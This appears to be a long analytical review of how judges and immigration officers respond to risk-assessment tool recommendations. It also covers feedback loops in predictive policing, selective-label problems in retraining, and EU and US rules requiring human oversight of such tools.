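A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 came close to isolating the effect of a recommendation. Pretrial officers could already tell judges by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law left the scoring formula alone and added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. A judge could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". If advice matters only as information about risk, the recommendation should have changed nothing. If advice also protects judges from blame, they should have become more lenient.

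Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. One of the study's two comparisons was between people with low or moderate risk and people with high risk, who received no recommendation. Release without a money requirement rose for the low- and moderate-risk group, relative to the high-risk group, by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, or by about half.

The other comparison covered borderline cases. Kentucky's tool gave defendants up to 24 points, and high risk began at 14. People with 13 and 14 points are much alike, but after the law only those with 13 got the recommendation. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to be lenient to defendants just below the cutoff. Judges heard that these defendants were "moderate" rather than "high" risk, and fewer of them had a felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage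 points. The estimated effect of the recommendation is the increase of 6.2 percentage points, a rise of about 40% relative to the 16% of people with 14 points who received leniency.

Both estimates are upper bounds, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the increase may have come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright compared decisions on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Subtracting the largest effect that the other 20% could plausibly have had leaves 4.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore made lenient decisions 30 to 40%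 more common in borderline cases.

That range doesn't include sampling error, and the figures from before the law cover less than three months. But a simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanor charge and had no risk points, so any judge could see they were low-risk without the score. The share treated leniently still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

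This is good evidence that recommendations influence decisions beyond the information they provide, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. The advice came from the state legislature, and some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law or to avoid having to give a reason. The effect was also limited, since judges still rejected the advice for about seven in ten people just below the cutoff.

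### A recommendation as a costly default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what happens when officials treat a recommendation as a default that is costly to leave. Let J be the harm of jailing someone needlessly and C the harm of releasing someone who then offends. A judge who cares only about these harms should release anyone whose chance of offending is at most

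J / (J + C)

Now suppose the tool recommends jail, and the judge expects extra blame, B, if a release against that advice goes wrong. The judge will release only people whose chance of offending is at most

J / (J + C + B)

If J is 1 and C is 3, the first cutoff is 25%. If B is 2, the second is about 17%.

Suppose 100 people each have a 20% chance of offending, given everything the judge knows, including the tool's advice. If the judge releases them all, 20 offend, for a total harm of 20 × 3 = 60. If the judge jails them all, 80 are in jail needlessly, for a harm of 80. Releasing them is better for society, but the judge also expects blame of 20 × 2 = 40 for the releases that go wrong. For the judge, releasing everyone therefore totals 100, compared with 80 for jailing everyone, so the judge jails them all. The advice has made the outcome worse, even though the judge understood it perfectly.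 McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation would be worse than none.

Albright's explanation of Kentucky uses similar reasoning in the opposite direction. If judges feared blame for bad releases before they received any advice, they may have started with the 17% cutoff. A recommendation to release would then have removed some of the blame and moved them back toward 25%. McLaughlin and Spiess also note that a default that is hard to depart from can improve decisions when officials and the tool's designer weigh errors differently. But officials then make less use of what they know about the case, and decisions improve only if the designer's priorities are better.

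The model suggests that a tool should less often give the kind of advice that distorts decisions, and should give no advice when it is least certain. A recommendation adds little information in uncertain cases but may cause just as much fear of blame. The paper does not test either idea on real officials.

People follow advice for reasons other than fear of blame. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people stayed closer to an algorithm's advice if they saw it before forming their own view than if they saw it afterward. This effect, called anchoring, would influence even a judge with no fear of criticism. Asking judges to note a provisional decision before they see the score might reduce anchoring, but it wouldn't remove the fear of blame.

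### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to advise officers on whether to detain the immigrants they arrest. Officers ask up to 178 questions, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. The tool rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight, and officers and their supervisors can override its recommendation.

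On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations, leaving only detention and referral to a supervisor. ICE also made referrals two-thirds less common, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after that date. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers rejected detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, although the tool now recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's advice.

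The study can't separate the effect of removing the recommendation from the effect of changing the risk scores, because ICE did both at once. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which represented detained immigrants in a lawsuit, described the new scoring in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (2020). Previously, unlawful entry added 14 risk points only for people who had arrived after 2014. The new version apparently added 14 points for everyone who had entered without inspection, and a total of 10 was enough for a high-risk rating. Someone who had crossed the border in 2005 could therefore become high-risk without doing anything new. An officer who then detained that person may have been reacting to the higher score, the missing recommendation or both.

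ICE also emailed its field offices to announce that the tool's recommendations would now comply with the president's 2017 orders on stricter enforcement. Officers may have responded to that message as well as to the software.

New York records suggest that pressure to detain people began before the software changed. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a sworn statement for the lawsuit, counts decisions about people whom the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk. The percentages below are based on those counts.

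| Period | People rated low on both | Tool recommended release | Officials released them or set bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 56% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 65% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 24% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 42% |
| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 95% | 21% |
| June 6, 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0% | 4% |

In early 2017, the tool recommended release for almost everyone in this group, yet officials released or set bond for only about a fifth of them, half the share in the previous year. The software change then removed a recommendation that New York officers were already mostly rejecting. The few remaining releases nearly stopped, but comparing the years before and after June 2017 would overstate the software's effect.

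After the change, the tool referred most of these low-risk people to a supervisor instead of recommending detention. In 2018 it referred 144 of 163, and officials released only five of the 163. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a neutral recommendation exposes officials to no blame, so they should be free to use their own judgment. In New York, the office was detaining nearly everyone, and a neutral recommendation did little to help people there.

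Officers may also have shaped the tool. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish (2019) used 1.4 million detention cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers' preferences helped explain changes to it. If ICE adjusted the tool to match what officers already wanted to do, officers who later agreed with it were sometimes following their own preferences rather than deferring to it.

### Who controls the settings

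An agency can change what its officials do by editing a tool's recommendations, while telling the public that officials still decide. When Vice asked about the tool's missing release option, an ICE spokesperson replied that deportation officers always made the final decision. That was formally correct, but releases had fallen by half. The spokesperson also said the tool could still make recommendations about bond, but in Hausman's New York data it had not recommended bond since February 2015.

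Kentucky's legislature had similar power over its cutoff. About 90% of defendants scored below 14 and qualified for the lenient recommendation, though judges had previously been lenient to only 32%. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, while a cutoff of 2 would have signaled that the state wanted more money bail. The scores would have been equally accurate at all three cutoffs. Kentucky set its cutoff through a public law, whereas ICE announced its change to staff by email.

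The New York lawsuit shows how hard it can be to undo such a change. In March 2020, a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to stop using detention practices stricter than those it had used before June 2017. According to the NYCLU filing, the office kept using the altered tool and added a worksheet where officers recorded their reasons. An ICE official testified that nothing else had changed.

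The case ended with the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The settlement required ICE to instruct officers that release was always available and that the tool "is not the final decisionmaker". ICE did not admit that it had ever had a no-release policy, and it remained free to change the tool.

Over the next three years, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, Newsday reports. The judge found that the office had made no meaningful changes and was violating the settlement. The Bronx Defenders, a legal group on the winning side, say in their statement *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that the judge ordered a compliance plan and longer monitoring. Releases did not recover, but the effect of the instruction is uncertain because there was no comparison office.

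Outsiders can challenge a setting only if they know about it. The lawsuit began with records that the NYCLU obtained under freedom of information law. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) report in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that ICE and its parent department still fall short of even minimal federal standards for disclosing their use of AI.

### Too much deference or too much distrust?

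Officials can defer to a tool too much, following advice they have good reason to reject, or distrust it too much, rejecting advice that is better than their own judgment. A single override rate can hide both problems, so the table separates overrides by the kind of advice officials rejected. The Virginia rates are those Hausman cites from Stevenson and Doleac, and strict advice in Virginia means a recommendation against diversion.

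| Setting | Rejected lenient advice | Rejected strict advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Utah | 72% | 16% |
| Bail in Kentucky | About two-thirds | No such advice |
| Sentencing in Virginia | 57% | 27% |
| Bail in Dane County | 11% | 48% |
| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Immigration detention before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |

Officials mostly rejected advice that went against their existing habits. Judges in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city already released most defendants, and they rejected about half of the strict recommendations. Utah's judges and ICE's officers were much harsher, and they rejected most of the lenient recommendations. This means the ICE officers did not generally trust the tool.

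The clearest evidence of too much distrust comes from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges' overrides were no better than random. ICE officers showed the clearest sign of too much deference. They rejected detention recommendations at nearly the same rate after the tool began recommending detention for many more people. This does not prove that they deferred too much, because Hausman did not measure whether the additional people detained would have fled or committed crimes, and some officers may have wanted to detain them anyway.

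Hausman suggests that ICE officers almost never rejected detention recommendations may be because they lack independence. They answer to supervisors, while judges have much more freedom to disagree. This could also help explain why some effects last longer than others. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studied a large Texas county that introduced a risk score policy overnight. Release on bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Kentucky's increase in leniency also faded, mostly after the period covered by Albright's data. In ICE's New York office, by contrast, releases were still close to zero more than two years after the software change.

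Protection from blame doesn't easily explain why the effects faded in court, since a recommendation should protect a judge as well after months of use as it did at first. Regular checks by supervisors may keep officers following a policy after its novelty has worn off. But the New York office was under political pressure to detain people throughout this period, so the difference between the office and the court may have little to do with supervision.

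## Feedback loops between predictions, enforcement and data

A feedback loop forms when officials act on a tool's predictions and their enforcement produces records that feed its later predictions. Computer scientists have proved that, under simple assumptions, such a loop can eventually send every patrol to a district with barely more crime than its neighbor. Simulations with real police data show less extreme versions of this effect. But no published field study appears to have followed a deployed tool long enough to measure the loop.

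### Crimes that patrols find and crimes that residents report

In policing, the loop has four steps:

1. Software ranks places by their recorded crime.
2. Commanders send more patrols to the places at the top.
3. Officers there notice offenses that would have gone unrecorded in a place without a patrol.
4. Those offenses enter the records, and the same places rank higher next time.

The third step depends on the type of crime. Burglary victims can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but people don't report their own drug possession, so it mostly enters the records when an officer finds it. The loop should therefore be strong for drug possession and weak for burglary or car theft.

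Patrols may also prevent crime. If officers deter burglars, reported burglaries will fall where they patrol, and the next forecast will send them elsewhere, so the loop corrects itself. Supporters of forecasting make this argument, but the trials in Philadelphia, Los Angeles and Shreveport did not show how much crime such patrols prevent.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied an imaginary city with two districts, A and B, and one patrol a day. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, and the color shows the district. Two rules describe each day:

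- To choose a district, draw a ball at random, send the patrol to the district of that color and put the ball back.
- To update the records, add another ball of that color if the patrol finds a crime. Otherwise, add nothing.

Suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to either district, and the urn starts with one ball of each color. If the first discovery is in A, A has two of the three balls and a 67% chance of getting the next patrol. A second discovery there raises the chance to 75%. Each new ball changes the odds less as the urn fills, so the split of patrols between the districts eventually settles, but at a random level. Every long-run split is equally likely, including 95% of patrols in one district and 5% in the other.

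More data at the start makes extreme splits less likely. Starting with ten balls of each color, A's long-run share falls between 29% and 71% in 95% of runs. But if the early data are lopsided, the imbalance tends to last. Suppose the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B only because police used to patrol A more. On average, A will keep getting 60% of patrols, even though the two districts have the same amount of crime.

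Now suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52%. In the model, B's share instead approaches 100%. The balls grow like money in two bank accounts, one paying 10% interest and the other 11%. The second account grows only slightly faster but eventually holds almost all the money.

Reaching the eventual outcome can take a very long time, though. If the urn starts with ten balls of each color, a calculation of the model's typical path puts B's share at only about 57% after 3,650 patrols, or ten years. Reaching 90% would take around three trillion patrols. If the rates are 10% and 20%, B's share reaches about 89% within the ten years. The proof shows where the process leads, but a small difference in crime could take far longer to matter than any police force will use the software.

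Real software may concentrate patrols faster than random draws would, because products such as PredPol flag the highest-ranked boxes. A box ranked just below the cutoff gets no patrols from the forecast.

### Giving less weight to expected discoveries

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. When a patrol finds a crime, the department adds it to the urn only with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district.

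Suppose A has 80 balls and B has 20. The patrol has an 80% chance of going to A, and a crime it finds there has a 20% chance of being counted. For B, the two probabilities are reversed. The product is 16% for both districts, so A no longer gains extra balls from having more patrols. New balls then arrive in proportion to the crime rates, and the split of patrols moves toward the split of crime.

Adding crimes that residents report, wherever the patrol is, also weakens the loop but does not remove it. The table shows what the model implies for B, starting with ten balls of each color. The row with reports assumes that residents report crimes at the same daily rates at which patrols find them.

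| What goes into the urn | B's share of patrols if rates are 10% and 11% | B's share if rates are 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes patrols find, after 3,650 patrols | 57% | 89% |
| Crimes patrols find, in the long run | 100% | 100% |
| Crimes patrols find plus residents' reports, in the long run | 54% | 73% |
| Crimes patrols find, with the correction, in the long run | 52% | 67% |

The correction works only under several assumptions:

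- The department knows each district's chance of getting the patrol, and officers go where the software sends them.
- Every district has some chance of a patrol.
- Officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts.
- Crime rates stay the same, so patrols neither deter crime nor move it elsewhere.

Police practice often violates the first two conditions. In Philadelphia and Plainfield, officers often did not patrol the places the software flagged. A rule that always picks the top 20 boxes never selects any other box, and reweighting the data cannot supply information about places nobody visited. A department could collect some of that information by sending a few patrols to randomly chosen places.

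### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known simulation with real data is *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, for every day of 2011. The study used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force, as The Markup (2021) notes.

To judge the police records, Lum and Isaac estimated separately where people used drugs. They combined a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics with a national health survey that asks about drug use. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city by this estimate, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

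The algorithm sent police back to areas with many recorded drug crimes. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though estimated drug use was similar in both groups. The algorithm repeated a bias that was already in the data. The simulated patrols did not add anything to the records, so this result doesn't involve a feedback loop.

Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop by assuming that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra crimes entered its data, the algorithm predicted an ever wider gap in crime between the targeted places and the rest of the city. Because the 20% was not measured, the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found that much more crime.

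One objection to the benchmark is that it places drug users at home, but people don't always use drugs there. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. The benchmark must still contain some error, but that error would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference.

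### Would leaving out drug crimes and arrests solve the problem?

PredPol's makers' stronger objection was that their product did not predict drug crimes. In *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*, an article on the news site Mic, a company representative said such crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The company also said it did not use arrest data. HunchLab's developers likewise said they focused on property and violent crime and relied on victims' reports.

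This limits what the Oakland study shows about the products police were using. It is also consistent with the study's main point, that a forecast based on drug enforcement would mostly predict where police look for drugs. But victims' reports are biased too, because people in some neighborhoods are less likely to call the police.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how much differences in crime reporting matter. They used a survey that asked roughly 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

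They used these rates to simulate six years of crime, then removed the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data and had it choose 50 hot spots a day, each a kilometer across. Because the crimes were simulated, they could compare the model's choices with the true hot spots.

Usaquén had the highest crime rate of any district and the lowest reporting rate. The model predicted only 20% of the true number of hot spots there, but 126% of the true number in Kennedy, where reporting was more common. A place in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A simple moving average of past crime had similar errors, so the errors came from the data rather than from PredPol's type of model.

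Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate helped only partly. Suppose two places in a district each have ten crimes, and victims report 20% of crimes in the district. By chance, police might hear of four crimes in one place and one in the other. Dividing both numbers by 20% gives estimates of 20 and five. The district's total is about right, but the software sends officers to the first place over the second, even though both have the same number of crimes.

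The study shows a lasting bias rather than a feedback loop, because it did not simulate patrols. The main harm also differs from the one in Oakland, because a neighborhood where people distrust the police may get too little protection. The direction of the bias will vary from city to city. In US research that Akpinar and colleagues review, victims in mostly Black communities were not consistently less likely to report crimes.

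### Arrests in Los Angeles

The main field evidence comes from the Los Angeles trial in which police received a map made by either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the people police arrested on algorithm days with those they arrested on analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

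The table adds up their counts for the three police divisions. It includes only Black, Latino and white people, and it scales up the algorithm figures for North Hollywood because that division had fewer algorithm days than analyst days.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white | 41% / 45% / 14% | 41% / 46% / 13% |
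| Arrests inside the flagged boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white | 49% / 40% / 12% | 56% / 34% / 10% |

Across the divisions as a whole, the ethnic mix of arrests was almost identical on analyst days and algorithm days. But this is weak evidence about arrests inside the boxes, which made up only 3% of the total on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days. Even a large change there would barely affect the overall mix.

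Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was seven percentage points higher on algorithm days. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), but there were so few arrests that the test would often have missed a real change of ten points. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the algorithm left the ethnic mix of arrests unchanged.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, a statistically significant increase. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Their explanation is reasonable, but dividing arrests by recorded crime could hide part of a feedback effect. The crime counts covered offenses of all types, so if extra patrols led officers to discover more offenses, both arrests and recorded crimes would rise, and the ratio might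 not change.

The trial also couldn't show whether a loop builds up over time. The type of map changed from day to day, and both the algorithm and the analysts drew on the division's crime records. An offense that police recorded on an algorithm day could therefore influence the analyst's map the following week. A loop would have affected both kinds of map, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

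Brantingham and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. They compared the algorithm only with the analysts, so they could not tell whether police were already arresting too many Black and Latino people. Their results cover only forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and they say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a department uses arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

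### Loops without an algorithm

Police commanders who study a map of past crimes can create the same loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using the city's crime records, and found that ordinary hot-spot policing also became biased through feedback. Predictive policing was on average more accurate and less biased than hot-spot policing over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer one.

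The direction of the bias was also unexpected. With all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's method and one common hot-spot method both sent a disproportionate share of officers to white neighborhoods. The Oakland result may therefore not hold in other cities or for other crimes.

An experiment with Colombian police suggests that officers often fail to account for unreported crime when they interpret crime records. In *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) showed police captains the number of crimes reported in two imaginary neighborhoods and the share of crimes that residents report in each. The captains earned money for correctly naming the neighborhood with more crime. For instance, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a rate of 50% imply 200.

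The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighborhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when it did not. When they could choose which information to see, 36% did not look at the reporting rates.

In another part of the experiment, one city started with a higher reporting rate, and choosing a city raised its reporting rate in the next round. According to an earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), 37% of the 182 captains it covers became stuck in a cycle of overestimating crime in the same city. Software that corrected for reporting rates did not help on average, because the captains who ignored those rates also tended to reject its advice.

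The officers in the experiment use crime data in their work, but the neighborhoods were fictional and no patrols took place. The experiment shows that human judgment can sustain a feedback loop, so dropping the software would not necessarily end it.

### When courts retrain a tool on the people they released

Courts can have a feedback loop too, because a court that updates its tool with recent cases has outcomes only for the defendants it released. This is known as the selective labels problem.

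Retraining can correct errors that make a tool too lenient while leaving in place errors that make it too strict, because a court sees whether defendants appear only if it releases them. Suppose a tool estimates that people without a car have a 40% chance of missing court, and the court detains everyone whose estimated chance is above 35%. The county then starts offering free rides, which would reduce the true figure to 20%. The court keeps detaining these people, so it never sees that their attendance would improve. If the tool's estimate were instead 20% and the true figure 40%, the court would release these defendants, see many of them miss hearings and raise its estimate at the next update.

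Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the available options allow. Their example can be adapted to a bail court where every defendant would return for trial, with nine in ten defendants in group 1 and the rest in group 2. A single number in the model sets how much more reliable it rates group 2 than group 1. The best available value is zero, which treats everyone alike.

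If the court starts with any value above zero, it detains everyone in group 1 and releases everyone in group 2. Everyone it releases returns for their hearings, so the new data appear to support the model. Retraining then pushes the value to its maximum, which gives the most extreme model available, and the court keeps jailing 90% of defendants, none of whom would have missed a hearing.

Valdrighi and colleagues built this example to be extreme, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually does. It also assumes that the court follows the cutoff strictly. Where judges often override the tool, as in the mid-Atlantic city, the court has outcomes for many high-scoring defendants. Even poor overrides produce data that can show where the tool is too strict. A court that required judges to follow the tool would lose most of that information.

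As a remedy, the paper proposes setting a plausible range for the unobserved outcomes, then choosing a model that does well even in the worst case within that range. The chosen model stays within a known distance of the right model, and that distance shrinks as the range narrows. In a lending simulation, this method worked nearly as well as knowing every outcome. Using it in court would require justifying the range set for people in jail.

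Never updating the tool is a poor solution too. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) recommends regular updates because old records reflect decisions courts made before they had the tool. The periodic evaluations under Europe's AI Act may also lead agencies to retrain tools that predict reoffending, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

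A score can also raise a person's later scores without retraining. Virginia's sentencing tool added points for people who had been in jail or prison many times. If a high score led a judge to choose jail over probation, the jail term could help raise the person's score at the next conviction.

### Looking for loops in the field

Researchers have observed some steps of the loop in real police work. In Los Angeles, police made more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes. In Chicago, people on the first heat list were arrested for shootings more often than similar people who were not on it, and later versions of the score used arrests for violence as an input. But nobody measured whether the extra arrests raised scores, or whether higher scores led to more arrests.

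Research from 2025 and 2026 has not filled this gap. The Baltimore study is a simulation, and the Colombian one is an experiment with imaginary neighborhoods. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a study of police AI in the UK, lists feedback loops among the risks of crime mapping but supports the point with the urn model rather than a measurement from a police force.

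Police data are hard to check because nobody has a complete record of crime to compare them with. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a partial check by looking for areas whose crime reports differ from those of otherwise similar areas. A department can use the method to decide where to investigate, but not to estimate how many crimes are missing from the data.

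A police force could test for a feedback loop without knowing the true amount of crime. It would label every recorded offense as either reported by the public or found by an officer, then randomly divide its districts into two groups that use the same forecasting software. The software's data would include officers' discoveries for the first group but not for the second. If patrols became more concentrated in the first group over a year or two, including those discoveries would be the likely cause.

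## Do rules requiring human oversight match the evidence?

Most laws on government use of AI rely on officials to catch a tool's mistakes, but give little guidance on how to check whether officials actually catch them. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but its oversight duty will not apply to police and courts until December 2027.

### The rules in December 2026

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on their personality traits or on profiling, which means automated analysis of their personal data. The ban does not cover tools that help an official assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

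The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, give examples of what the ban covers and what it allows. Police may not predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Rating children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is probably banned too. The ban doesn't cover place-based prediction, as long as the score for a place doesn't become part of a score for a person. A judge deciding whether to detain someone accused of a serious crime may use a risk tool, even one that considers income and employment.

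Most of the tools researchers have tested in the United States would therefore probably be legal in Europe. Chicago's first heat list is harder to classify. It scored people by their links to murder victims, much as the banned system scores children by their friends. But it predicted who would be murdered, and the ban covers only predictions of who will offend. A similar list might be legal even if police used it to look for suspects, as they did in Chicago. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under it, so enforcement had not yet clarified such cases.

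Tools that assess a person's risk of offending for law enforcement but fall outside the ban count as "high-risk", and the Act requires human oversight of them. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

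None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for police and court tools, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to bring older tools into line, unless the design changes significantly before then. The regulation also changed the rules on training, so organizations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough and only have to take measures to support staff learning.

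A narrower EU rule already requires a person to review every match when a computer screens air passengers for possible links to terrorism or serious crime. In a 2022 case that the Commission's guidelines cite, the EU's highest court held that reviewers must use objective criteria to identify false matches.

In the United States, the main federal rules are in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo that replaced the Biden administration's guidance. It covers federal agencies such as ICE but not state courts or local police, and it exempts national security systems. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety (quoted in the law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal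 Use of AI*). Another law firm's summary, Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, says agencies must train the staff who use such AI, offer appeals and make it possible for people to intervene. Agencies must stop using a system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. They can waive some requirements but must publish their reasons.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article on this guidance, argues that broad principles need "intermediate instruments" to turn them into working procedures. For human oversight, one such instrument would be a test of whether officials catch errors.

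State and local rules are patchy, and Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that legislatures and police departments are still writing them. Some older state laws cover court tools. A 2019 Idaho law requires the builders of pretrial tools to open their data and records to public inspection, and bars them from claiming trade secrets. A California law from the same year requires pretrial agencies to check their tools' accuracy at least every three years. Both laws mainly concern the tool rather than how well judges use it.

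### Green's argument

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit fully automated decisions, and some require that officials keep their discretion. Others require "meaningful" human involvement, for instance by mandating training or an explanation of the tool's output. All of them assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

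Green finds that research doesn't support this assumption. People often follow a tool's bad advice, and when they reject its advice, they often make the result worse. This isn't surprising, because an official who could spot wrong predictions using the same facts as the tool would have little need for it.

Human oversight that doesn't work can still make a poor tool look acceptable. When people complain that an algorithm is unreliable, an agency can answer that a human makes the final decision, and the vendor can blame that human for mistakes. ICE gave that answer after it stopped its tool from recommending release. Wisconsin's Supreme Court likewise allowed judges to use COMPAS, whose formula is secret, on the condition that its scores did not determine the sentence.

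Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. A court that expected judges to correct a risk score, for example, would need evidence that their corrections improve results. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and approve or reject the tool.

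### In defense of the override

About one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the tool, using facts that it lacked. Judges can also catch faulty records that a formula would use uncorrected, because a defendant can tell them that a conviction on file belongs to someone else. Overrides also produce data that can show whether the tool is too strict.

Someone who may lose their liberty arguably also has a moral right to a decision by a person who listens and can be held responsible, even if a formula would make slightly fewer mistakes.

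These are good reasons to let officials override a tool, which Green's proposal would not prevent. But they give less support for relying on overrides as a safeguard, because a court can't reliably tell in advance which judges will do better than the tool.

Green's proposal requires evidence from an agency that wants to adopt a tool, but not from one that continues to rely on unaided officials, who may make worse decisions. A fairer standard would compare officials who have the tool with officials who do not.

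### Do the usual requirements work?

No court or police force appears to have tested any of the usual oversight requirements by applying it to a randomly chosen group of officials, and the available evidence is mostly indirect. Researchers have studied overrides most, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still found limited evidence about when overrides help.

Officials who have the power to override a tool may not use that power, or may use it badly. ICE's officers rarely overrode advice to detain, and most of the mid-Atlantic city's judges did no better than chance when they overrode their tool. Requiring a second person to check the decision may not help if both face the same pressure, as ICE's officers and supervisors did.

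There is little evidence that training stops automation bias. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey in *Human Factors* concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Much of that research involved tasks such as flying aircraft, so training might work better in court, but nobody seems to have tested this. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act relies too heavily on developers to make users aware of the bias, and doesn't adequately address causes such as the tool's design and the setting in which people use it. A warning about automation bias would do little to change the decisions of an officer whose supervisor expects detentions.

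Training officials in what to decide may have more effect. Mecklenburg County's magistrates set bail less often after the county encouraged staff to favor release, though other policies changed around the same time.

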